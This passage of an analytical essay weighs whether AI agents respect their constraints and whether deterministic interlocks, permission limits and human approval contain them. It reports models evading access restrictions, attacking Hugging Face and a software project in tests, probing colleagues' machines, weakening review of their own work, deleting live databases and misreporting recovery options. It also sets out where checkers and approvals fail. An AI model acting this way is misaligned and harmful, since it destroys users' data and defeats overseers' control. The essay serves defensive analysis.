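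In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it got past the restrictions on outside access and published its results. The conflicting instructions could explain why it tried to post publicly, which on its own would be overreach, but not why it spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to stop it.

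The contrast with earlier models is probably slightly overstated, since the March monitoring had already found workarounds. OpenAI also attributes the older models' restraint in this evaluation to their being less persistent and failing to find a weakness. A low rate of evasion can mean either that models respect their limits or that they try briefly and fail. The March figures don't show which, and only respect for limits would be likely to last as models become more capable.

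OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. The company had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. The model then stayed within its limits for longer, so some apparent defiance may be a failure to remember instructions.

OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, since steps that each look acceptable can add up to something a user would never approve. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. When OpenAI published its account, several weeks of restored access had passed without any serious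 circumvention. That is encouraging, but the record is short and covers a small group of users under close watch.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The most serious cases come from cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one such evaluation, run under reduced safeguards, led to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

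A similar case occurred the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test with open internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, switched off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) investigated the incident. In 100 simulated scenarios, again without those filters, Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of such an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for six other models. Mythos 5 often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles.

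AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately disabled the filters to find the limits of what the models could do, and optimists can fairly point out that hardly anyone uses AI under these conditions. The report describes no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

That reply works better for some missing safeguards than for others. A classifier outside the model can block an attack, but it does not make the model less likely to attempt one. So when testers switch the classifier off, the results are still evidence about the model's behavior, which is the subject of premise 2. Premise 3 covers whether the classifier would have blocked the attack.

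Other production safeguards do change the model's behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during tasks of this kind. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that deployments are safer than tests. But the instructions depend on the model following them, so they offer less assurance than a barrier that holds whatever the model outputs. A 100-fold fall from a high rate can also leave a rate higher than a company would accept. If a model without these safeguards did something dangerous in 30% of hard hacking tasks, it would still do so in about three in 1,000 with them.

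The tests also give some idea of what triggers the behaviour. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's scope, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed. Tasks seem particularly risky when they have no honest solution and no easy way to give up.

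Averages over all runs can hide how strongly the behaviour depends on the situation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Such a model could have an excellent record in everyday use because everyday use rarely puts it in that kind of situation.

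It is also hard to decide what such a model has "recognised". Anthropic found that in several incidents Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. If a model wrongly concludes that its target is part of the exercise, its written reasoning contains no plain admission that it is breaking a rule. A strict reading of the definition would then classify the case as overreach, even though the model tries just as hard to get past the safeguards.

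### Whether laboratory results over-read staged scenes

Much of the older evidence for strategic behaviour comes from invented scenarios, and its methods have drawn serious criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Several teams believed they had succeeded. One of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

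Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming literature. They argue that it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in terms of human intentions without a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may have been scheming, or it may have been obeying an unusually blunt instruction. A control run without that instruction would help distinguish the two.

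They also question how much a chain of thought reveals. When researchers gave models a hint about the right answer, the models often used it but mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. A more mundane explanation than deception, which some people suspected, is that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. If so, investigators who rely on it will sometimes miss that a model recognised a constraint, and may at other times read too much into a stray sentence.

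Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, argue for stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They accept that models could learn to scheme, partly because their training data are full of human schemes.

Since that objection was published, models have acted against their constraints outside staged scenes, which answers part of it. Nobody scripted the attack on Hugging Face, and the systems involved were real. However, the task was still an artificial hacking challenge, so the incident provides little evidence of how often an accounting assistant would do anything comparable. The public coding sessions are less dramatic but cleaner evidence, because ordinary users asked for ordinary work and some agents still weakened the review of it. After 2026, it is hard to maintain that strategic action against constraints is an artefact of the laboratory, although the criticism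 still applies to claims about its frequency and motives.

The mundane explanation of motives, that the agent is just trying to get the reward or finish the task, has held up quite well. Terrace suspected that Nim signed more or less at random until the food arrived. AISI similarly concluded that its agent acted as it did to complete the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours task completion causes the bad reasoning, though they call their evidence indirect. This is only modestly reassuring, because a safeguard has to withstand the same attempt whatever the motive. But an agent trying to finish its task has little reason to attack safeguards that are not in its way, so giving it solvable tasks and an acceptable way to give up should reduce the number of attempts.

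Staged tests can now also make models look safer than they are. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in AISI's simulations, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so AISI could not confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, by contrast, might be lower if the model believed that real people were involved, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

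### Which deployments the premise covers

For a document summariser, premise 2 holds almost by design, since there is hardly any constraint that it could get round.

It also holds reasonably well for coding agents on short, solvable tasks with a person at the keyboard. Even in the less favourable count, about one session in 50 involved severe weakening of review, and some of those cases were overreach. That rate is low enough if the agent works in a disposable copy of the project and cannot alter the process that determines whether its change goes live, but far too high to ignore if it can alter that process.

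The premise is much less reassuring for an agent with production credentials, even if that agent evades safeguards no more often than others do. Its worst action may be irreversible, so a company would want an evasion rate many times lower than any the public sessions support. OpenAI's internal rate looks low enough for some purposes, but it comes from one company's staff, and the monitor used to measure it was also a safeguard that most customers' systems may lack.

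For agents that run for days, the evidence now points against the premise. These agents meet more obstacles and have more time to look for a way around each one, and where many of them work together, cheating can spread from one agent to the next. After OpenAI retrained its long-running model and added a monitor that covered the whole run, the model behaved acceptably for several weeks. This suggests that companies can make the premise hold with extra work, but they cannot take it for granted. The premise also fails for capable models that are given very hard security tasks and have had their usual protections removed.

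All of these judgements also depend on the model. In AISI's simulations, eight recent models attempted attacks at rates ranging from zero to 60% in the same scenarios. A company that swaps a new model into an existing deployment has to gather the evidence again, even if the task, permissions and user stay the same.

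## Interlocks that check each action outside the model

A company could skip some of that repeated testing if its safeguards worked the same way with any model. This is the main attraction of putting an interlock between the model and its tools, since the interlock's rules hold whatever the model outputs.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design with three steps. The model proposes an action by choosing from a finite list of action types and filling in the details. A checker then allows or denies the proposal, using rules that people wrote in advance and facts such as who the user is. If the checker allows it, a separate trusted program carries out the action, so the model never sends commands to sensitive tools itself. Bhattarai and Vu work at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, but the design comes from computer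 security, where the idea of a small checker that every request must pass dates to the early 1970s.

The checker is ordinary software rather than a second language model, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead another model that reads it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) added one short phrase to what 11 AI judges read about harmful requests. For eight of the judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A rule that compares an amount with a limit can't be misled this way because it doesn't interpret text.

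### A refund agent with a spending cap

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can look up an order, propose a refund or pass the customer to a person. A customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived broken.

1. The model proposes a refund of $80 on that order.
2. The checker looks up the order in the shop's own database, ignoring anything the customer or the model wrote about it. It allows the refund only if the order belongs to the signed-in customer, the amount is no more than the customer paid (less any earlier refunds), and the day's refunds stay within $5,000.
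3. The checker reserves $80 of the daily allowance, and a payment program, which alone holds the shop's payment password, sends the money.

If the connection drops, the shop may not know whether the payment went through, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that guards against this by keeping the reservation in place until the outcome is known. The checker also fails closed, denying an action if a record it needs is missing or unreadable. Programming this takes some care, because a rule that denies refunds on orders already marked as refunded could otherwise let a second refund through when the mark is missing.

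The daily limit matters more than a limit on each refund, because an agent could make hundreds of small refunds. Write *s* for the amount already refunded or reserved today, *v* for the proposed refund and *c* for the cap. The checker allows the refund only if

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*.

The total starts each day at zero, and no allowed refund can take it above *c*. So the shop can lose at most $5,000 a day through refunds, or $35,000 a week, no matter how many the model proposes.

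Ray works out which rules a checker of this kind can enforce. Roughly, every violation of the rule must happen at a definite moment that the checker can detect from its records. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets this condition, as does a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn access. The checker can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because when the payment is due, its records can't show whether the confirmation will ever come.

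### A guarantee that ignores motives

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If every action passes through a deterministic checker that contains no language model and applies its rules correctly, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the checker denies.

Given those conditions, the proof is almost immediate. The theorem is useful because it covers every possible sequence of outputs, whatever the model's motives. The refund cap holds whether the model misreads a price, follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email, or has planned for weeks to empty the account. Premise 2 looked weak for long-running agents, but the optimist reply does not depend on it for actions that an interlock fully controls.

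Repeated attempts are also less effective against a fixed rule. A safeguard that fails at random will eventually let one through, but a rule that denies an $8,000 refund once will still deny it on the 500th request. More attempts help only if the rule has a gap, though a persistent agent is more likely to find one.

Tests in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) are consistent with this. Attackers tried to misdirect two small models whose actions had to pass a deterministic checker. They succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts against one model and 12 of 156 against the other. Every success involved the same task, falsifying the content of a report, which the rules allowed. The choice of model affected how often that attack worked but did not make any other kind of attack possible.

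### What the proof takes for granted

The hard part is meeting the theorem's conditions. The first is complete coverage, which requires every action that matters to pass through the checker. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that blocks every tool by default and opens only what the customer's rules permit, but AWS applies those rules only to traffic that goes through the gateway. If the shop's agent also had a command line on a server that stored the payment password, the refund rule would protect very little. Companies therefore also need restricted credentials. Sankar and colleagues' checker is stricter and refuses any tool whose effects it cannot determine, such as general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one set of attack tests.

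The second condition is correct code, which is harder to meet than it sounds because the rules can be wrong even when the checker follows them perfectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example much like the shop's. A tool is supposed to be able to refund $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the tool would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless because it makes the rule too strict, but a checker would also enforce a rule that allowed too much.

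Sankar and colleagues wrote their checker in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. They point out that the proof cannot catch a mistake in translating a written policy into those rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often a language model makes such mistakes. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline agent and 13% for a retail agent. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a block on every tool, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started.

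With the repaired rules in place, 2.6% of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records broke company policy, down from 66.3%. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The remaining violations show that an agent can comply with the enforced rules and still break the policy behind them. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, makes explicit that a checker cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. A checker also depends on accurate facts. If someone has tampered with the company's address book, the checker can follow its rules exactly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

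Third, the model must not be able to alter the checker. *Agenra*'s design lets the agent request actions but not change the policy, register trusted facts or issue approvals. Some coding agents have already weakened the review of their own work. An agent that can edit any file in a project may also be able to edit the checker's rules if the company keeps them in that project.

The last condition is that the harm must be detectable from a single action, or from that action and the checker's records. Bhattarai and Vu say their design secures authorisation but not overall safety. An agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases with the checker on, compared with 41.0% without it.

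Harm can also be spread across several agents. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that any dangerous program can be split into two parts, neither of which is equivalent to the whole. If two agents run one part each, and each has its own checker, the agents can complete the dangerous computation together even when both checkers work flawlessly. A single checker with access to both agents' records would have a better chance of catching this, but the agents may belong to different companies.

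These conditions are much easier to inspect than a model's motives. An engineer can list the routes to the payment system and read the refund rule in an afternoon. But the inspection covers only one deployment, and someone has to repeat it whenever the company adds a tool.

### How much of a policy a checker can enforce

The guarantee would be of little practical use if most of the rules companies care about were too vague for software to check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for symbolic guardrails, their term for checks that use explicit logic instead of a model's judgement. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements, with many expecting the agent to know what was unsafe.

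They then studied three benchmarks in detail, covering an airline booking agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. About 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

| Benchmark and model | Requirements software could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Task success, without and with guardrails |
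|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline), GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| τ²-Bench (airline), GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| CAR-bench (car), GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| MedAgentBench (medical), GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

The violations in the table are breaches of rules that software could have enforced. There were none with the guardrails on, but only because the same checks that define a violation also block it. The more important result is that task success rose in every comparison, contrary to the common objection that guardrails get in the agent's way. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result and gives it a chance to try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that blocking a bad change can prevent damage that would make the rest of the task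 impossible.

The evidence that guardrails do no harm is better than the evidence that they help. Neither airline improvement was statistically significant, and with only 50 tasks the test could easily have missed a modest loss. For the medical assistant, the gain was significant against one version of the tools but not against a more free-form version, which already reached 64%. Sankar and colleagues tested five small models on a larger set of customer-service tasks and found that success fell slightly, from 72.7% to 68.9%, when the checker gave no reason for a refusal. When the checker named the broken rule and added a hint, success fell only to 70.9%, which was not a significant drop.

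The 74% counts requirements without weighing how much harm each one prevents. The requirements that software could not enforce include bans on inventing information and giving medical opinions, which may matter more for a medical assistant than several of the rules that software can check. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the medical policy, because that benchmark had none.

Even so, these results support premise 3 in narrow deployments. They also suggest that many developers have neglected easy protections. In the airline benchmark, for example, the original tools let an agent cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, and the only safeguard was the prompt.

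### No checker can sort programs perfectly

Franco and Gershenson also prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking programs that don't, which seems to undermine the whole approach.

The reasoning rests on the halting problem. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes a database if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the program is dangerous, a checker has to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. Listing known dangerous programs does not help either, because anyone can rewrite a program in endless ways without changing what it does.

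Real computers have limited time and memory, so it is possible in principle to predict whether an agent will ever do something dangerous. But Franco and Gershenson show that this can still take an impractical amount of computing.

An interlock avoids most of this because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do or classify every action correctly. It can refuse everything it doesn't recognise as safe, including many harmless actions. The refund agent submits an order and an amount rather than a program, so the check only compares two numbers and always finishes.

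That reply fails once the list of permitted actions includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code the model writes. Coding agents normally have such a tool, and as Franco and Gershenson point out, approving it in effect approves every program it can run. A company can still use an interlock, but it has to be at the edge of the agent's workspace, to control what leaves, and the company must rely on isolation for everything inside. Franco and Gershenson claim that complete verification is impossible, but they don't claim that this rules out safe agents.

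Refusing harmless actions makes an agent less useful, and how much less varies greatly with the task. Sankar and colleagues tested a strict setting in which agents could read records but change nothing. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. In telecom, where few tasks required one, ordinary success hardly moved. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a usable system should wrongly block less than 5% of actions and lose less than 10% of its task success. The read-only setting misses the second target by a wide margin overall but meets it easily in telecom.

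A more selective rule interferes less with legitimate work, but it can still block some of it. Yu and colleagues' banking agent could pay only people whom the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with 16 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

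Interlocks reduce usefulness even more when a rule depends on meaning, such as whether an email contains private information, because a fallible model then has to make the judgement. Ray tried to calibrate 23 AI judges so that each would miss at most 5% of violations, but every one ended up blocking everything. In a separate live test, a strict judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

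The shop can tolerate some wrong refusals by passing the blocked refunds to staff. But if staff have to handle most refunds, the shop gains little from the agent and will be tempted to loosen the rules.

### Work that nobody can specify

Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, drawing on five years at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on things like guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. They started by knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered. For example, a sensor had to report a given quantity at fixed intervals, with no more than a stated amount of noise.

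Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud-computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An AI that could do such work would be valuable because nobody can write down in advance what it should do. Achiam had called for hundreds of pages of specified behaviours and error tolerances, but Byrnes thinks such a document would not help.

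For a narrow deployment, the natural reply is that engineers only have to specify the outcomes that must not happen, not what good work is. A commenter on Byrnes's essay makes this point using the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents. If lightning must not strike a device, its designers can require that it never be outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything else it might do. The refund rules similarly limit how much an answer to an angry customer can cost, without defining what a helpful answer looks like.

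Byrnes anticipated a version of this and replied that a smart system will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions. His reply is strong if the agent can do anything the list doesn't mention, but weaker if the agent can take only the actions on a list of permitted ones, because any loophole must then lie within those actions. The refund agent might pay people who don't deserve a refund, but it can't pay them more than $5,000 a day in total.

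Some fields need a longer list than others. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools across airline, retail and telecom customer service, which one person could read in a morning. Medicine looks much harder. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated version of one of Leveson's methods on the medical-records assistant, it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many probably overlapped, but someone would still have to find the ones that matter.

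Byrnes's other main argument is about differences between the test environment and the real world. He compares reliable narrow AI to a car that engineers have tested only on a dry indoor track at low speed, and he doubts that it would cope with cold rain. This argument applies fully to the model but much less to the checker, since the refund cap works the same way however oddly the model behaves. The checker's rules can still go out of date when the business changes. If the shop starts selling gift cards and lets the agent issue them, the agent can give away money in a way the refund cap doesn't cover. Someone has to notice this gap before the agent or a dishonest customer exploits it.

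The reply stops working as the work becomes more open-ended. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents in Hong and colleagues' review had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. An agent with a browser or a command line can cause the same bad outcome through too many different actions for anyone to list. Anton Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, suggests limiting things that engineers can measure whatever the AI is doing, such as its computing power and electricity. These limits, some of which companies can build into hardware, would still apply to a research agent that runs for a week. They would cap the scale of its work, but they could not distinguish a useful experiment from one that introduces a flaw into the next model.

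## Permission limits and human approval

An interlock covers only the actions that pass through it, so a company also has to control what its agent can do by other routes. The usual method is permission gating, where the company gives the agent only specified permissions and requires human approval for specified actions. The permission limits work just as well overnight and on the thousandth request, but approval works only if a person reads the request and understands what the action would do.

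### Limits that need no attention

Suppose a company wants an agent to write a weekly sales report. The agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to log in to the sales database. An administrator can issue a read-only one. If the agent later sends a command to delete a table, the database checks the credential and refuses. This works even if nobody notices the command and, as with an interlock, regardless of why the agent sent it.

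This applies the rule of least privilege. The database itself rejects forbidden commands, so the limit holds even for commands that never reach an interlock. Someone has to think carefully about the limit when issuing the credential and again whenever the task changes.

Permission limits don't protect against an agent that can reach a more powerful credential than the one it was given. Coding agents on a developer's own computer usually run with all of that developer's privileges, so restricting an agent's token achieves little if a broader one is stored in a file the agent can read. Least privilege also can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires, so an agent that has to edit customer records can still edit the wrong ones.

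Tight limits can also be hard to keep in place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It argues that permissions fixed in advance suit agents poorly, because nobody can predict every file a task will need. When a limit blocks legitimate work, people tend to remove it. One user switched off delete protection so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

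### What commercial agents ask and what they enforce

Michael and Roesner (2026), two researchers at the University of Washington, compared what users can choose with what the software then does in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave each agent access to something where they could, such as a test email account or a folder. They then set it tasks under each available setting and tried to take the access away.

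| Agent | What the user can set | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Usually asked, but an AI reviewer sometimes approved instead |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to folders, on request | Old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Access to accounts such as Gmail | Asked before every action that needed permission |
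| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | Acted without asking |
| Codex (desktop) | AI review on or off for the whole session | Asked by default |

The clearest mismatch between a permission setting and its enforcement was in the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but users who choose that setting presumably expect to see every such action, and they could not turn off the hidden reviewer without revoking the tool.

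Claude Cowork's on-screen warning implied that starting a new task would end a permission. The new task did start without it, but the permission was still active if a user reopened the old task. ChatGPT's agent mode read Gmail without asking for permission, although OpenAI's chat mode needed permission to do so.

The research proposals were stronger on enforcement. Twelve of the 21 enforced their rules deterministically, either in ordinary software or by asking the user to make each decision, and eleven gave the rules a formal basis. None combined both features with low effort for the user. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial agents did.

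Michael and Roesner could only observe the commercial agents from outside, and companies update these products often, so individual faults may have been fixed. What matters more for premise 3 is the broader pattern that researchers know how to build permission systems that behave like interlocks, but the products people use mostly rely on the user's attention or on another AI model.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

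Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove that they approve without reading, because users who read every request would also approve 97% if they refused only harmful requests and those made up the other 3%.

A better test is to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

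The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic also used the result to promote a product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, if real developers rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

People did considerably better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, for example by permanently deleting an old work file or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven. (Some were fairly benign, such as calling an airport to confirm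 a flight, which most people approved.)

The conditions probably explain much of the difference. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of those requests went too far, which gave people a reason to stay alert. A developer sees long runs of harmless requests in technical language and only occasionally a bad one.

Yan also tested whether people would set limits in advance if the software made it easy. Another group chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. The few "never" rules automatically blocked every overreaching action they covered. But when the assistant asked, people in this group approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests, and they ended up blocking fewer of them than the people who reviewed every action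 by hand.

Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of these, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that people save their attention for requests that look risky.

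This helps only if risky requests look risky. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but even an attentive user can't tell what the script will change without reading it.

### Alternatives to approving everything

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. They expected that the person would then approve actions without scrutiny, or that a less safe system without the approvals would outcompete the one that required them. Something like both has happened within Claude Code, where users approve almost everything and, by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

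They regard approval of every action as one extreme form of oversight and suggest several alternatives. Auditors can assess a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can bring in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a system can learn to pass uncertain or risky decisions to a person. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that mistakes do less harm and fewer actions need approval.

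Zhong and colleagues built a working example of the last idea, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

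The user decides once, at the end of the work, when the actual changes are visible, and doesn't have to predict the effect of each command. A tired user might still accept all the changes without reading them. Undoing changes also can't reverse a leak, because once an agent's provider or an attacker has a password, the user can't take it back. The file system therefore still blocks access to sensitive files or asks the user for approval before the agent opens them.

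Anthropic's answer is to have a second model approve actions. This reviewer, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It did far better than the testers, but it depends on a model's judgement, so it is not an interlock. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these cases it usually recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

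A 17% failure rate is much better than a distracted person achieves, but it is far too high for an action that nobody can reverse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people can take reviews seriously. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but a user who rejects a plan has at least considered it.

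### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the usual recovery function would not work, but he got the data back.

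The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing blocked the command. An agent doing development work could also reach the live database, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said should never be possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", The Stack reported. It also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code.

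A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, using an access token Crane had created for managing web domains. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

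The token covered not only web domains but a whole account at Railway, which hosted the database, according to a summary of *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway's Abdelwahab. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion they made on its website, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately, Abdelwahab explains. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions sent by software. It also recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported, but only after an outage that Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours.

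| Standard limit | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented it only if every credential within reach was separate too |
| No right to delete live data | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, if the limit covered the stored token |
| Backups the agent cannot delete | Would not have prevented it, but would have guaranteed a recovery | Would have made the loss temporary without the host's help |

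Both cases support premise 3. An ordinary limit would have prevented each deletion without anyone improving the model or working out why it acted as it did. The Replit agent said it had panicked, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The companies' fixes were equally ordinary. Neither agent seems to have bypassed a safeguard that had blocked it, so both deletions look more like overreach than strategic action. We can therefore learn little from them about how well the same limits would hold against an agent trying to get past them.

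The cases also suggest that companies often leave these limits out. Replit sold a product without a separation that its own chief executive considered essential. Railway sensibly delayed deletions made through its website, but not those made through the route that agents use. Customers can't easily discover such gaps before an accident, and a small firm may not have anyone whose job is to look for them. Safer defaults from the supplier would probably help more than advice to customers, because they also protect people who never change a setting.

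Zhong and colleagues' collection suggests that such losses are not isolated. Among the reports that showed whether the harm was recoverable, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports. These are public complaints and security reports, which over-represent disasters, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage.

Limits do not always work when people use them. In 147 of the reports, a safeguard in the agent's own software failed or did not fit the task. Many of these safeguards checked a command's wording, although the harm depended on what the command did to the files. A limit in the database or file system is more dependable because it applies to what the command does.

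### Comparison with the two-person rule

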